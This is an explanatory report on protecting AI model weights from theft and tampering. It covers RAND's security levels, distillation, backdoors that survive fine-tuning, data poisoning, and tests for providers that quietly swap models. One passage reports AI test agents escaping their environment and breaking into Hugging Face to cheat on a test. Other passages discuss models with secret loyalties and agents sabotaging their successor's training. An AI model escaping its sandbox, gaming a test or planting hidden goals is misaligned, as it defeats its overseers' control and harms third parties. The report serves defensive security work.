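A model creator holds the original weights, usually in many checkpoints, and has to stop people from copying or changing them. A thief has to get a very large file out of the company, while someone tampering with a model may need to get only a few bytes in, so the defences against the two only partly overlap. Companies and governments have so far written more about theft.

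### What a thief gains

Someone who steals a trained model can use it without paying to train it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief pays only to run the model, and RAND put that cost at less than $0.005 per thousand tokens. At that price, $78 million would pay for about 15.6 trillion tokens, or nearly 12 trillion words.

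A thief also needs the model's architecture, but RAND considers that harder to keep secret than the weights. It is small enough for an engineer to remember, many employees have to know it, and the thief may be able to infer it from how the weights are arranged.

A company that serves a model through an interface can watch for misuse, close abusers' accounts and quickly improve its filters. It has none of these controls over a stolen copy. The thief can run the model without the company's filters and fine-tune it to weaken its refusals. The company can't recall the stolen copy either, because the thief can easily make more identical copies.

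A stolen copy can also help an attacker find bit flips that would damage the original, and it reveals some of the techniques used to make the model (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*).

### How long a theft takes

Take a model with 70 billion weights, each stored in two bytes:

size = 70 billion × 2 bytes = 140 gigabytes = 1,120 gigabits

time = 1,120 gigabits ÷ 1 gigabit per second = 1,120 seconds, or about 19 minutes

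The largest models take up terabytes, according to RAND. Two terabytes would take about four and a half hours at the same speed, so a thief could still finish overnight.

These times explain why security specialists want to limit how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. A server that answers questions only has to send out text. If it serves 1,000 users at once, at 50 tokens per second each and 4 bytes per token, it sends 200 kilobytes per second. If the hardware limits outgoing data to that rate, copying a 140-gigabyte model takes about 8 days and copying a two-terabyte model takes 116 days, even if the thief uses the whole connection and every customer stops getting answers. A thief who uses only 1% of the connection to avoid notice would need more than two years for the smaller model and about 32 years for the larger one.

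Some of RAND's experts called such limits extremely useful and thought they would hardly affect legitimate use, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. A limit suits a server that only answers customers with text, but images and video need far more capacity, and researchers move whole checkpoints between machines as part of their work. A thief can also shrink the file first. Rounding the weights from 16 bits to 4 reduces 140 gigabytes to 35, which would pass through the limited connection in about two days. Network limits also don't stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a portable drive.

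### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND's 2024 report is the most detailed public account of how somebody might steal weights. It draws on interviews with 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at leading AI companies and 6 government security specialists, and lists 38 attack methods in nine categories. Many are ordinary, such as exploiting software that nobody has updated, guessing passwords, or finding a forgotten copy of the weights on a less secure machine. Others involve physical access, such as plugging in a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device. The list also includes bribery, extortion, planting a job candidate and, most extreme, a military takeover of the building.

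The experts rated how feasible each method was for five classes of attacker, on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers then defined five security levels (SL), each meant to stop one more class:

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, access logs, standard security products |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, monitoring of every copy, outside security reviews |
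| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Restricted interfaces to the weights, approval by several people, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on output, confidential computing, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

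Each security measure is introduced at the lowest security level meant to stop attackers who could plausibly use the method it blocks. Eight of the 38 attack methods are probably feasible only for the two strongest classes of attacker, so a company that worries only about criminals may never have considered them.

RAND stresses that strength in one area doesn't make up for weakness in another. If an attacker tries one method from each of the nine categories and the company has an independent 95% chance of stopping each, it has a 63% chance (0.95⁹) of stopping all nine. Being certain to stop one of them would raise this only to 66% (0.95⁸).

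The levels summarise expert opinion. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about how many employees should have access to the weights. Some wanted to reduce the number to a few dozen at most, which others called unnecessary or impossible.

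They did agree that insiders were a serious risk and that confidential computing was the best next step. Confidential computing keeps the weights encrypted except inside a protected part of the processor, so even someone who controls the rest of the server can't read them. In mid-2024, RAND judged the technology not yet ready for commercial use with large models. It also considered SL5 unattainable at the time and thought reaching it would probably take help from national security agencies.

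### What levels companies have reached

No public record shows which of RAND's security levels each company has reached. RAND offered the levels as guidance, not certification, so a company that claims to have reached one is relying on its own assessment.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it gave one of the more specific accounts of the threats it was protecting against. It said its more than 100 new security controls, including early limits on outgoing data, were aimed mainly at sophisticated attackers who don't work for states. That goal corresponds roughly to RAND's SL3, but SL3 includes many insiders, while Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders.

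Brass-Gershovich and colleagues at RAND write that most leading developers "might already be implementing" the measures of the lower levels. This is a guess about companies they didn't inspect, and it refers to a parallel set of levels they define for protecting research ideas. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) write that AI companies face state threats that no single company can handle alone. The more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts they drew on ranked a national strategy for deterring theft and sabotage as the top priority, confidential computing fourth, and a tamper-resistant hardware module for storing weights eighth.

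Protocols for auditing AI companies' security came seventh, which suggests that the field still lacks an accepted way to check a company's claims. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, a company that sells such audits, as the paper discloses. This conflict of interest is a reason to discount the ranking somewhat, but outside checks are still needed because customers and governments currently have little besides the companies' own statements.

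### Leaks so far

RAND counts one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently. LLaMA leaked in early 2023, about a week after Meta began offering it to researchers who applied for access. In January 2024, a model called Miqu appeared on Hugging Face. The head of the French company Mistral confirmed that it was one of Mistral's models and said an employee of a customer with early access had leaked a compressed version of an older model.

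In both cases the weights leaked through people the creator had chosen to give them to, and nobody had to break into the creator's own systems. Shared weights are only as secure as the least careful recipient keeps them. Neither leak is much evidence of how well the companies' own servers would resist a capable intruder. RAND warns against drawing strong conclusions from the small number of known cases, because state attackers often go undetected for years and victims don't always disclose what they find.

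### Copying a model through its answers

Someone can also copy much of what a model does without ever obtaining the file. Suppose the refusal model, with its weights 2 and 0 and its bias of −1, is available only through an interface that returns the score for each request. Three questions reveal all three numbers:

1. A harmless request without the word scores −1. Both inputs are 0, so the bias is −1.
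2. A harmful request without the word scores 1. This is w1 − 1, so w1 is 2.
3. A harmless request with the word scores −1. This is w2 − 1, so w2 is 0.

RAND calls recovering a model in this way model extraction. Large language models have far too many weights for anyone to solve for them so easily, but it may be possible to recover part of a model. In 2024, researchers spent less than $20 on queries to recover the complete final layer of two small OpenAI models, using details about word probabilities that the interface provided at the time.

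If the interface shows only whether the model refuses, a copier can no longer work out the numbers by asking questions, because a model with 7, 0 and −3 would refuse exactly the same requests. But a copier doesn't need the original numbers if other numbers produce the same behavior. In distillation, the copier collects a model's answers to many questions and trains another model to give similar answers.

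Stanford's Alpaca project showed in 2023 how cheaply a model's behavior can be copied from its outputs. The researchers generated 52,000 examples with an OpenAI model for less than $500 and fine-tuned the smallest LLaMA model on them. In their informal tests, the resulting model followed instructions much like the OpenAI model. It wasn't as capable overall, and distilled models usually aren't, because they learn only from the questions the copier asked and may not be able to learn all the answers.

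Distillation bypasses most of the measures that protect the weights file. If the 52,000 answers used to train Alpaca had been 100 words each, they would have totaled about 30 megabytes, thousands of times less than the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model. A limit on outgoing data can't stop this, because the answers are what the company sells. To counter distillation, RAND's levels include limits on how many questions one account may ask, but a copier can get around them by opening many accounts.

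Distillation is also hard to prove. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had seen signs that DeepSeek had trained on answers from OpenAI's models. Outsiders couldn't check this because OpenAI's access logs and DeepSeek's training data were private. By then the web also contained so much chatbot-written text that a developer could train on some of it by accident.

### Whether open-weight models make theft pointless

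Free open-weight models may be only months behind the best closed ones, so a thief could wait for a comparable free model instead of stealing one. RAND accepts part of this argument, agreeing that protecting particular copies of a model's weights from theft has no value once the creator has published them.

Stolen weights also lose value over time. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, matching a model that cost $78 million in computing would cost about $10 million two years later. Someone who only wants a chatbot without safeguards has little reason to break into a well-defended company.

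The objection is much weaker for a thief who wants what only the newest model can do. For example, the first model that can find serious flaws in widely used software gives defenders months to repair them before an open-weight model catches up. An attacker who steals the model on the first day has the same months to exploit those flaws. An intruder who stays inside the company's network can also take each new model as it appears, and so keep up with the leader indefinitely without paying for training. Open-weight models therefore make most old weights nearly worthless, but the newest weights keep most of their value.

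The objection doesn't apply to tampering. A creator that plans to give its weights away still has to make sure that nobody plants a backdoor in them before release, and if someone does, more people may end up running the altered copy.

### Sabotage and subversion

RAND's report deals only with theft, and some of its measures do little against tampering. The backdoor in the digit classifier described earlier required changing six weights, or 24 bytes at four bytes each. A limit on outgoing data does nothing to stop an attacker from sending in such a small change. Access controls, approval by several people and monitoring employees help against both theft and tampering.

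Banerjee and Aarne divide tampering by purpose into sabotage, which makes a model worse (for instance, less intelligent or more expensive to run), and subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. They expect ordinary benchmarks to reveal sabotage fairly easily, and consider sabotage unlikely until AI matters more to weapons and national power. Benchmarks may be less reliable for this than they expect, because a company can recognize a loss only if it knows how good the model should have been. If sabotage from the start of training makes a new model 3% less capable, the company has no undamaged version to compare it with and may blame its own design.

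Subversion can be as crude as a political slant in all of a model's answers. Testers can find this by asking about politics often enough, though they may not agree on what a neutral answer would be. A backdoor is harder to find. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a coding assistant that writes subtle vulnerabilities only when it recognises an American company's code. If most new software came from a few coding assistants, subverting one would compromise thousands of programs at once.

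Banerjee and Aarne worry most about what they call a secret loyalty, in which a model pursues the attacker's interests on its own initiative, without a trigger. This threat is still a prediction. The model would have to judge when it could act unobserved, and they thought the models available when they wrote couldn't do this but future ones might.

### Who would tamper, and with what access

Banerjee and Aarne describe four kinds of attacker:

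| Attacker | Aim | Access | Their estimate of the likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | Espionage, sabotage, military advantage | Network intrusion, recruited employees, suppliers | The most likely |
| Insiders | Ideology, a grievance, or work for a foreign state | Legitimate access to training systems and data | Moderate |
| Misaligned AI agents | Goals that their developers didn't intend | Whatever access the company has given them | Low at the time, rising with ability |
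| Terrorist groups | Propaganda, damage to an enemy's military systems | Mainly public training data | Moderate, with less chance of success |

An outsider who plants text on the web has to get it past the developer's filters, and Banerjee and Aarne calculate how good those filters would have to be to stop it. They assume that about 287,000 tokens of poisoned text are enough at any model size, and that a very large model trains on 100 trillion tokens. If the filters catch 99.9% of the poisoned text, the attacker has to supply a thousand times as much, or 287 million tokens, which is still only 0.00029% of the training data. The calculation extrapolates from the 250-document result to a model with 5 trillion weights, so the exact figure deserves little trust. It does show that even with a very good filter, the amount of text an attacker has to plant may be manageable.

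Insiders can poison training data more effectively than outsiders. They can read the filtering code and write examples that pass it, or alter the filter itself. They can also reach the smaller, mostly private datasets used for post-training, which Banerjee and Aarne suspect companies check less carefully than text from the web. In Phantom Transfer, an attack they cite, a language model failed to filter out the poisoned examples even when the researchers had told it exactly how the attack worked. Some outsiders may also be able to influence post-training. If a company trains on its users' ratings, a group of users could provoke bad answers and then rate them highly.

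Executives can often override security rules and can present unusual access as a business need. The engineers who run the training have less authority, but they work directly on the data and weights, usually with less scrutiny. Requiring two people to approve a change restrains both groups, provided neither person can fire the other.

A misaligned agent would resemble an insider, because companies give AI models access to their code and want them to do more AI research. Banerjee and Aarne worry that such an agent could interfere with its successor's training to pass on its own goals. Their low estimate for this threat is the one most likely to go out of date, because it depends on what the newest models can do.

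They leave out criminal groups because tampering pays less than stealing weights or holding data to ransom. This seems hasty, since a backdoored coding assistant could give attackers access to many companies at once, and criminals already trade that kind of access. But a group able to tamper with a leading model could probably also steal it, and the theft would be easier to make money from.

Signed checkpoints can't prove that nobody tampered with the training between them. Banerjee and Aarne suggest recording the weights, data and settings at every step so that an auditor could retrace the run, though they acknowledge that this would take a lot of storage. For the model with 70 billion weights, saving 140 gigabytes at each of 100,000 steps would take 14 million gigabytes for the weights alone. They also recommend planting known bad examples in the data to check that the filters still catch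 them, and having several people approve a model before it goes into use.

### The ByteDance intern

The best-known case of an insider interfering with training happened at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. In October 2024, ByteDance confirmed that it had dismissed an intern that August for maliciously interfering with model training in a research project. It said the interference had not affected its commercial products or its large language models. It also said that social media claims that the incident had involved more than 8,000 chips and cost tens of millions of dollars were greatly exaggerated. The following month, Chinese media reported that ByteDance was suing the intern for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million.

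The dismissal and ByteDance's accusation are well established, but the method and the amount of damage are not. Anonymous posts claimed that the intern had hidden destructive code in shared model files. ByteDance did not publish technical evidence that outsiders could check, and its lawsuit does not prove what happened. If the company's account is right, this was sabotage, and nobody has suggested that he planted a backdoor.

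The case still matters for estimates of who can tamper with a model, because by the company's account even an intern had enough access to disrupt other people's training runs. Colleagues tend to notice this kind of sabotage because their experiments fail, but an insider planting a backdoor would try to make everything appear to work.

### What the law requires

Two American states have passed laws requiring the largest AI developers to explain how they protect their weights. California approved *Senate Bill No. 53* on 29 September 2025. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December and an amended version in March 2026. The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

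California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act have nearly identical requirements for securing model weights. Both apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and both require developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a page from a public collection of AI laws, the framework must cover how the developer secures "unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same words.

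That wording covers both tampering and theft, whether by insiders or outsiders. But neither act sets a minimum level of security. Each developer has to follow a framework that it writes itself, so a company that promised little would have little to comply with. The developer may also leave sensitive details out of the published version. Neither act defines "unreleased", either. The word most naturally means weights that the developer hasn't published, including those behind a commercial chatbot, but a developer could argue that it means only models not yet on the market.

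Both acts count unauthorised access to weights, or their modification or theft, as a reportable "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a developer's best model were stolen and nobody was hurt, the developer would not have to report the theft on that ground. But it would have to report a model that deceived it to get around its controls in a way that materially increased the risk of catastrophe, even if nobody was hurt. California gives developers 15 days from discovering an incident to report it. New York gives them 72 hours from when they have good reason to believe one has occurred. Both shorten the deadline to 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. In New York, penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which is small compared with the cost of training a leading model.

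The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) goes into more detail. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's binding AI Act. Signatories commit to keeping the risks from "unauthorised releases, unauthorised access, and/or model theft" at an acceptable level. Each signatory defines which attackers its security should stop. These must include insiders and non-state outsiders, but they include states only if the company expects states to attack. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists protection of unreleased parameters among the measures that follow from this goal. Signatories must also report how far their security matches recognised guidance, and the code gives RAND's report as an example.

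The security commitment lasts until the signatory publishes the weights or securely deletes them. It doesn't apply to a model less capable than one that anyone can already download. This exemption writes the open-weight objection into the code. It makes sense for theft, since a thief would gain little from the weaker model, but less sense for tampering, which the commitment doesn't mention by name. A company could serve an exempt model to millions of customers, and a backdoor in it would harm them just as much whether or not a better model was available for free.

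## What model consumers have to protect against

How a consumer gets a model determines what it can check. A law firm that downloads a model can hash, scan and test the file. A hospital that fine-tunes a downloaded model on its own letters, or merges it with other models, ends up with weights that match no published hash. A shop that sends its customers' questions to a provider's API receives only text and has no access to the weights.

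| Consumer | What could be wrong | Possible harm | Checks available | What the checks can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads weights | Lookalike upload, hijacked account, backdoor planted before release | Malware, false answers, hidden behaviour | Creator's hash or signature, file scan, own tests | Tampering before the creator signed the files |
| Fine-tunes or merges | Backdoored base model or adapter, base model built to record training data | A backdoor in the consumer's own product, leaked private data | The same checks on every ingredient before training | A backdoor in a genuine ingredient |
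| Uses an interface | Cheaper or altered model under the advertised name | Worse answers, weaker safeguards, invalid research | Statistical tests of the answers, attestation where the provider offers it | Rare replacements, close relatives of the model, rare triggers |

### Lookalike uploads and hijacked accounts

PoisonGPT relied on an account name with one letter missing, but attackers can also fake the other signs that a page is genuine. CipherWatch's *Fake OpenAI Repository on Hugging Face Reached #1 Trending* (2026) describes a repository that used OpenAI's branding and cited invented research papers. Its makers apparently used fake likes, follows and downloads to push it to the top of the site's trending list. The headline's figure of 244,000 victims is doubtful if the attackers inflated the download count. The repository delivered information-stealing malware, but a similar page could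 just as easily offer a backdoored model.

The same trick can work on a company's own staff. A security researcher once registered an unverified organisation on Hugging Face under a company's name, and employees joined it because they thought it was official. Whoever runs such an account may be able to read or alter any models that employees upload to it.

Popularity is therefore poor evidence that a model is genuine. Getting the account name or signing identity from the creator's website is safer than getting it from the hub's search results. A trial run can also miss a backdoor, since Khilar's models answered about 88% of ordinary questions correctly with or without one.

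A hijacked account is harder to spot than a lookalike because the name is right. An attacker who gets a creator's access token, which works like a password for programs, can replace the weights on the real page. Techzine reports that Hugging Face revoked a number of tokens after an earlier exposure. A consumer that recorded the hash of the version it tested, and loads only that version, is safe from later replacements. A new consumer has no earlier hash and has to rely on the creator's signature.

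### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's conclusion that the agents had inferred that the site might host the test's solutions and were trying to cheat.

There is no sign that the agents changed any weights. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported no evidence of tampering with public models and said the company had verified its container images and published packages as clean. In a technical report published in August, OpenAI said the agents ran commands on 41 production servers and took credentials, private data and four private code repositories. Its account of the intrusion doesn't mention the agents copying or altering any hosted weights.

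However, Hugging Face made its statement only three days after the intrusion ended, while it was still assessing the effect on customers' data. The statement also covers only tampering with public models, not the copying of private ones.

The agents had the means to alter some weights. They found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset and confirmed that the accounts had write access, which would normally let the agents replace files in those users' repositories. They also modified one of Hugging Face's private code repositories and proposed merging the change, but it never went into production. The agents wanted test solutions, so they had little reason to tamper with models, but an attacker who wanted to could have used the same access.

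A swap can also happen after the download. Many companies keep copies of outside software in an internal store, as OpenAI did. The agents exploited a flaw in OpenAI's store so that a request for a trusted container image (a packaged software environment) could have returned the agents' own image under the same name. OpenAI found no evidence that any other job had fetched that image. A company that keeps models in such a store should check their hashes each time it loads them, not just when it downloads them.

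### Whether fine-tuning removes an inherited backdoor

Training the base model on the hospital's own clean data sometimes partly removes a backdoor. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2025) planted an ordinary backdoor in a language model that judges whether a text is positive or negative. When they fine-tuned the model on clean examples of the same task, the attack success rate fell from 100% to 70%. Existing types of backdoor lost 50% to 70% of their effectiveness after several rounds of fine-tuning.

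But Cui and colleagues also built a backdoor designed to last, and it still worked 100% of the time after the same clean training. It kept more than 99% of its effectiveness over several rounds of training, including training on unrelated tasks. The attacker acted only before releasing the model and didn't need to know what the consumer would train it on.

Good results on the consumer's own task are weak evidence that fine-tuning has removed a backdoor. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a model that reveals its system prompt when the input reaches a certain length, so there is no suspicious word to look for. After the model was fine-tuned on the unrelated task of sorting news articles, the attack still worked about 40% of the time. The model sorted 91.55% of articles correctly, compared with 91.68% for one fine-tuned from a clean base, a difference too small for any consumer to notice.

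Fine-tuning can even activate a backdoor. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the planted behaviour rarely appeared straight after pre-training, because the model hadn't yet learned the conversation format that agents use. Fine-tuning on clean data taught it the format, and the backdoor began to work. Someone who tested only the base model could have thought it much safer than it was.

*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) links a backdoor's survival to how strongly the model has learned it and whether training on clean data pushes the weights against it. A consumer can't measure either factor without knowing the trigger.

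Merging models, which means combining their weights, often by averaging, can pass on a backdoor too. The backdoored refusal model has weights 2 and −2 and bias −1, while the clean one has weights 2 and 0 and the same bias. Averaging them gives weights 2 and −1 and bias −1. A harmful request with the trigger word then scores 2 − 1 − 1 = 0, which isn't above zero, so the merged model answers it. If the merge includes two clean models and one backdoored one, the weight on the trigger is about −0.67, the score is about 0.33, and the model refuses again. Large networks don't combine this simply, but the example shows why a single backdoored model can be enough to compromise a merge.

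*You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026), from the security company Semgrep, compares inherited behaviour with a compiler that Ken Thompson described in his 1984 Turing Award lecture. The compiler secretly added a backdoor to programs it compiled, including new versions of itself, even though the compiler's own source code looked clean. A model's backdoor is less reliable because it has to survive training and may fade, whereas Thompson's compiler inserted the backdoor afresh each time.

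The best time to check is before fine-tuning, when a consumer can still compare the base model and any adapters with their creators' hashes. Afterwards, a consumer could subtract the base model's weights from the fine-tuned ones, as in Khilar's method. This can expose a backdoor that the fine-tuning added, but not one inherited from the base model, because both models contain it and the subtraction largely cancels it out.

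### Base models that record the fine-tuning data

A corrupted base model can also expose the data the consumer trains it on. Training changes a neuron's weights in proportion to its inputs, so the change contains information about the training example. Suppose a neuron receives the inputs 3 and 5, the loss rises by 0.2 for each unit increase in the neuron's sum, and the learning rate is 0.1. One update changes the weights by −0.06 and −0.10 and the bias by −0.02. Dividing the weight changes by the bias change recovers the inputs, 3 and 5.

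Fine-tuning leaves a record of the training examples in a model's weights, but later examples normally blur it. In *Privacy Backdoors*, Feng and Tramèr (2024) altered base models so that certain neurons respond to very few examples and then stay inactive for the rest of training. Each of these neurons preserves a record of the examples it responded to, and an attacker who later gets the fine-tuned weights can read it.

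In a small image network with 64 such neurons, most of the recovered pictures were indistinguishable from the originals. Some attempts failed, for instance when two pictures activated the same neuron and came out mixed together. Feng and Tramèr also recovered dozens of training examples from two transformers, one for images and one for text.

An attacker who can only query the fine-tuned model learns less, but could still tell with 100% accuracy whether a given example was in the training data. That alone could reveal that someone was a patient at a particular clinic. For simple models, the attacker could also recover whole training inputs.

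A common defence, differential privacy, adds random noise during training and gives a mathematical limit on how much the model can reveal about any one example. Developers often choose a loose limit because they expect real attackers to learn far less than it allows. With a corrupted base model, attackers learned nearly as much as the limit allowed, so a loose limit gave little protection.

Feng and Tramèr tested the case where a consumer fine-tunes a whole model to sort inputs into categories. They left adapters to future work, and their transformers were much smaller than today's leading language models. A separate paper with the same main title, *Privacy Backdoors* (2024), reports a simpler attack that reveals whether an example was in the training data and works on several kinds of model, including those that generate text. It recommends that creators publish checksums (hashes), which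 would help consumers detect altered re-uploads but wouldn't protect them from a creator who builds in the leak.

### Silent replacement by a provider

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists models that a provider might secretly serve instead of the advertised one, such as a smaller model from the same family, a version with rounded weights, a fine-tuned version or an unrelated model. A provider can save money by using a cheaper model for some requests while charging for the advertised one.

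The risk is greatest with unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found 17 such services in 187 research papers. Individuals who disclosed little about themselves ran 15 of them. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% of questions on a medical test correctly through the official interface, but only about 37% through the three resellers examined closely. The resellers' scores on a measure of harmful answers ranged from somewhat below the official model's score to nearly twice that score.

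Zhang and colleagues then looked for each model's fingerprint, a characteristic pattern in its answers to chosen questions. Of the 24 model endpoints they tested at these resellers, 11 failed. A failed test suggests a swap but doesn't prove one, and the three popular resellers tested may not represent the rest. A pass applies only to the period of the test, because the reseller could change models the next day.

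### Testing which model answers

If the advertised model is open-weight, the consumer can run a trusted copy and compare its answers with the provider's. Because a language model's output is usually partly random, single answers prove little, and the consumer has to compare many of them statistically.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, count how often two answers to the same prompt have the same token in the same position. They then calculate

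distance = agreement within A + agreement within B − 2 × agreement between A and B

where A is the trusted copy and B is the provider's model. Suppose the trusted copy answers a question with "yes" 80% of the time and "no" 20% of the time. Two of its answers agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. If the provider's model gives each answer half the time, two of its answers agree with probability 0.5, and so do one answer from each model. The distance is 0.68 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.18. If both models said "yes" 80% of the time, the distance would be zero.

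With 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers per prompt from each side, the test detected rounded or watermarked models with a median probability of 77.4%, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models, for less than $1 each, and it flagged 11. At that false-alarm rate, one would expect only one or two flags if all the providers were serving Meta's weights unchanged. A flag doesn't show whether the provider rounded the weights, set up the software wrongly or used another model.

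If a consumer runs the test every week and it has a 5% false-alarm rate, an honest provider has a 93% chance of failing at least once in a year. The consumer should therefore repeat a failed test before accusing the provider.

Detecting a provider that replaces only some answers is harder. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a method that ranks each of the provider's answers among many answers from a trusted copy of the model. If the models are the same, every rank should be equally likely.

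Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, instead use the trusted copy to measure how surprising each answer is. The surprise of one token is −log(probability), which is 0.7 for a token with a probability of one half and 6.9 for one with a probability of 1 in 1,000. The score for a whole answer is

z = (total surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

If the model's expected total is 40 with a standard deviation of 6, an answer with a total of 62 scores about 3.7. The method counts any score above 3 as atypical.

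Honest providers can also produce unusual answers because they use different settings, such as the temperature, which controls how often the model picks less likely tokens. Mei and colleagues therefore find the temperature that best fits all the answers together, then count how many answers are still atypical. In one setup, they flag a provider if more than 7 of 200 answers are atypical. They chose the limits by running the real model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, depending on the setup.

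On 26 endpoints that appeared honest, the false-alarm rate was never above 6.9%. The researchers then simulated cheating by mixing in real answers from other models. The chance of detecting it for Qwen3.8-27B, with 200 requests and 10% of the answers replaced, was as follows:

| Substitute | Answers of up to 30 tokens | Answers of up to 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another family | 100% | 100% |
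| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts relative | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous version, from another provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer's own platform | 42% | 0% |

An audit cost less than 16 cents in fees plus a few minutes on a graphics processor. The test works well when the substitute differs greatly from the original model, but it may miss a provider that uses the previous version. In the worst case, when a quarter of the answers came from the old version, the test detected the substitution only 7% of the time, even with 400 requests.

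The test can also flag a provider that uses the right model. One provider openly added its own system prompt, and the test flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. Mei and colleagues report that adapted versions of the two older methods never detected 10% replacement in their main short-answer comparisons. Their paper comes from a company, TokenRhythm Technologies, so an independent comparison would carry more weight.

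These tests need a trusted copy, which consumers don't have for closed models. Consumers can instead compare a reseller's responses with those from the official interface, or look for fingerprints that identify the model. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) describes LLMmap, a tool that uses eight questions to distinguish 42 model versions with more than 95% accuracy. However, *What the Middleman Delivers* (2026) cites work in which researchers fine-tuned a weaker model to imitate a stronger one's fingerprint.

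Consumers can also watch for changes over time. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) proposes asking questions for which two answers are almost equally likely, so that a tiny change in the weights can change which is more likely. This costs about a thirtieth as much as the next-best method that uses only the model's answers. It detects changes from the model the consumer first tested, but can't show that this was the right model.

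All of these methods are better at catching a provider that cuts costs than one that serves a backdoored model. If a provider replaces 1 answer in 1,000, an audit of 200 requests has only an 18% chance of including a replaced answer. Even if the provider serves a backdoored copy all the time, the audit may find nothing unless it includes the trigger.

### Models that can act

A tampered model is more dangerous when the surrounding software lets it run commands, send e-mails or make payments, because it may do damage before anyone reads its output. Such an agent also reads web pages and files, which gives an attacker more places to put a trigger, and it often works on a computer that holds passwords and access keys. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (Haryati and Zychlinski, 2026) demonstrated that altered weights alone can make a tool-using agent leak secrets while it appears to work normally.

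Consumers can limit the damage even if they can't inspect the weights. They can keep passwords away from the agent, restrict which computers it can contact, require a person to approve payments and deletions, and record every command in a log the agent can't alter. They should also test the model with the tools it will have in deployment, because a test in an ordinary chat can miss behaviour that appears only when the model can act.

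### The record of known poisoned models

Semgrep wrote in July 2026 that there was "no public evidence that widely used open-source models have been deliberately poisoned". The cases described so far don't contradict this. PoisonGPT was a demonstration released under a false name, and the only evidence that someone poisoned DeepSeek's R1 is the claim of the person who says he did it. The hundreds of malicious models that JFrog counted contained harmful programs, which scanners can find without testing how the model answers.

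The less likely researchers are to discover a poisoned model, the less reassuring it is that they haven't reported one. Suppose a consumer initially thinks there is a 5% chance that a model has a backdoor. If researchers would have found and reported it 90% of the time, the lack of a report lowers the chance to about 0.5%. If they would have done so only 10% of the time, the chance falls only to about 4.5%.

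The absence of reports is good evidence that the most popular open models haven't been crudely tampered with. Millions of people use them, and someone would probably have noticed if one wrote gibberish after a common phrase or gave everyone the same false answer. But it is only weak evidence against a backdoor aimed at one company with a rare trigger, because Semgrep itself says that nobody can reliably detect such backdoors, and a competent attacker would have good reason to keep quiet.

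Semgrep recommends that independent auditors examine models and how developers trained them. As a security company, it may benefit from more concern about the problem, but the recommendation is sound. A clean audit would be more informative than the current lack of audit results if the auditors also published how often their methods find backdoors planted as a test.
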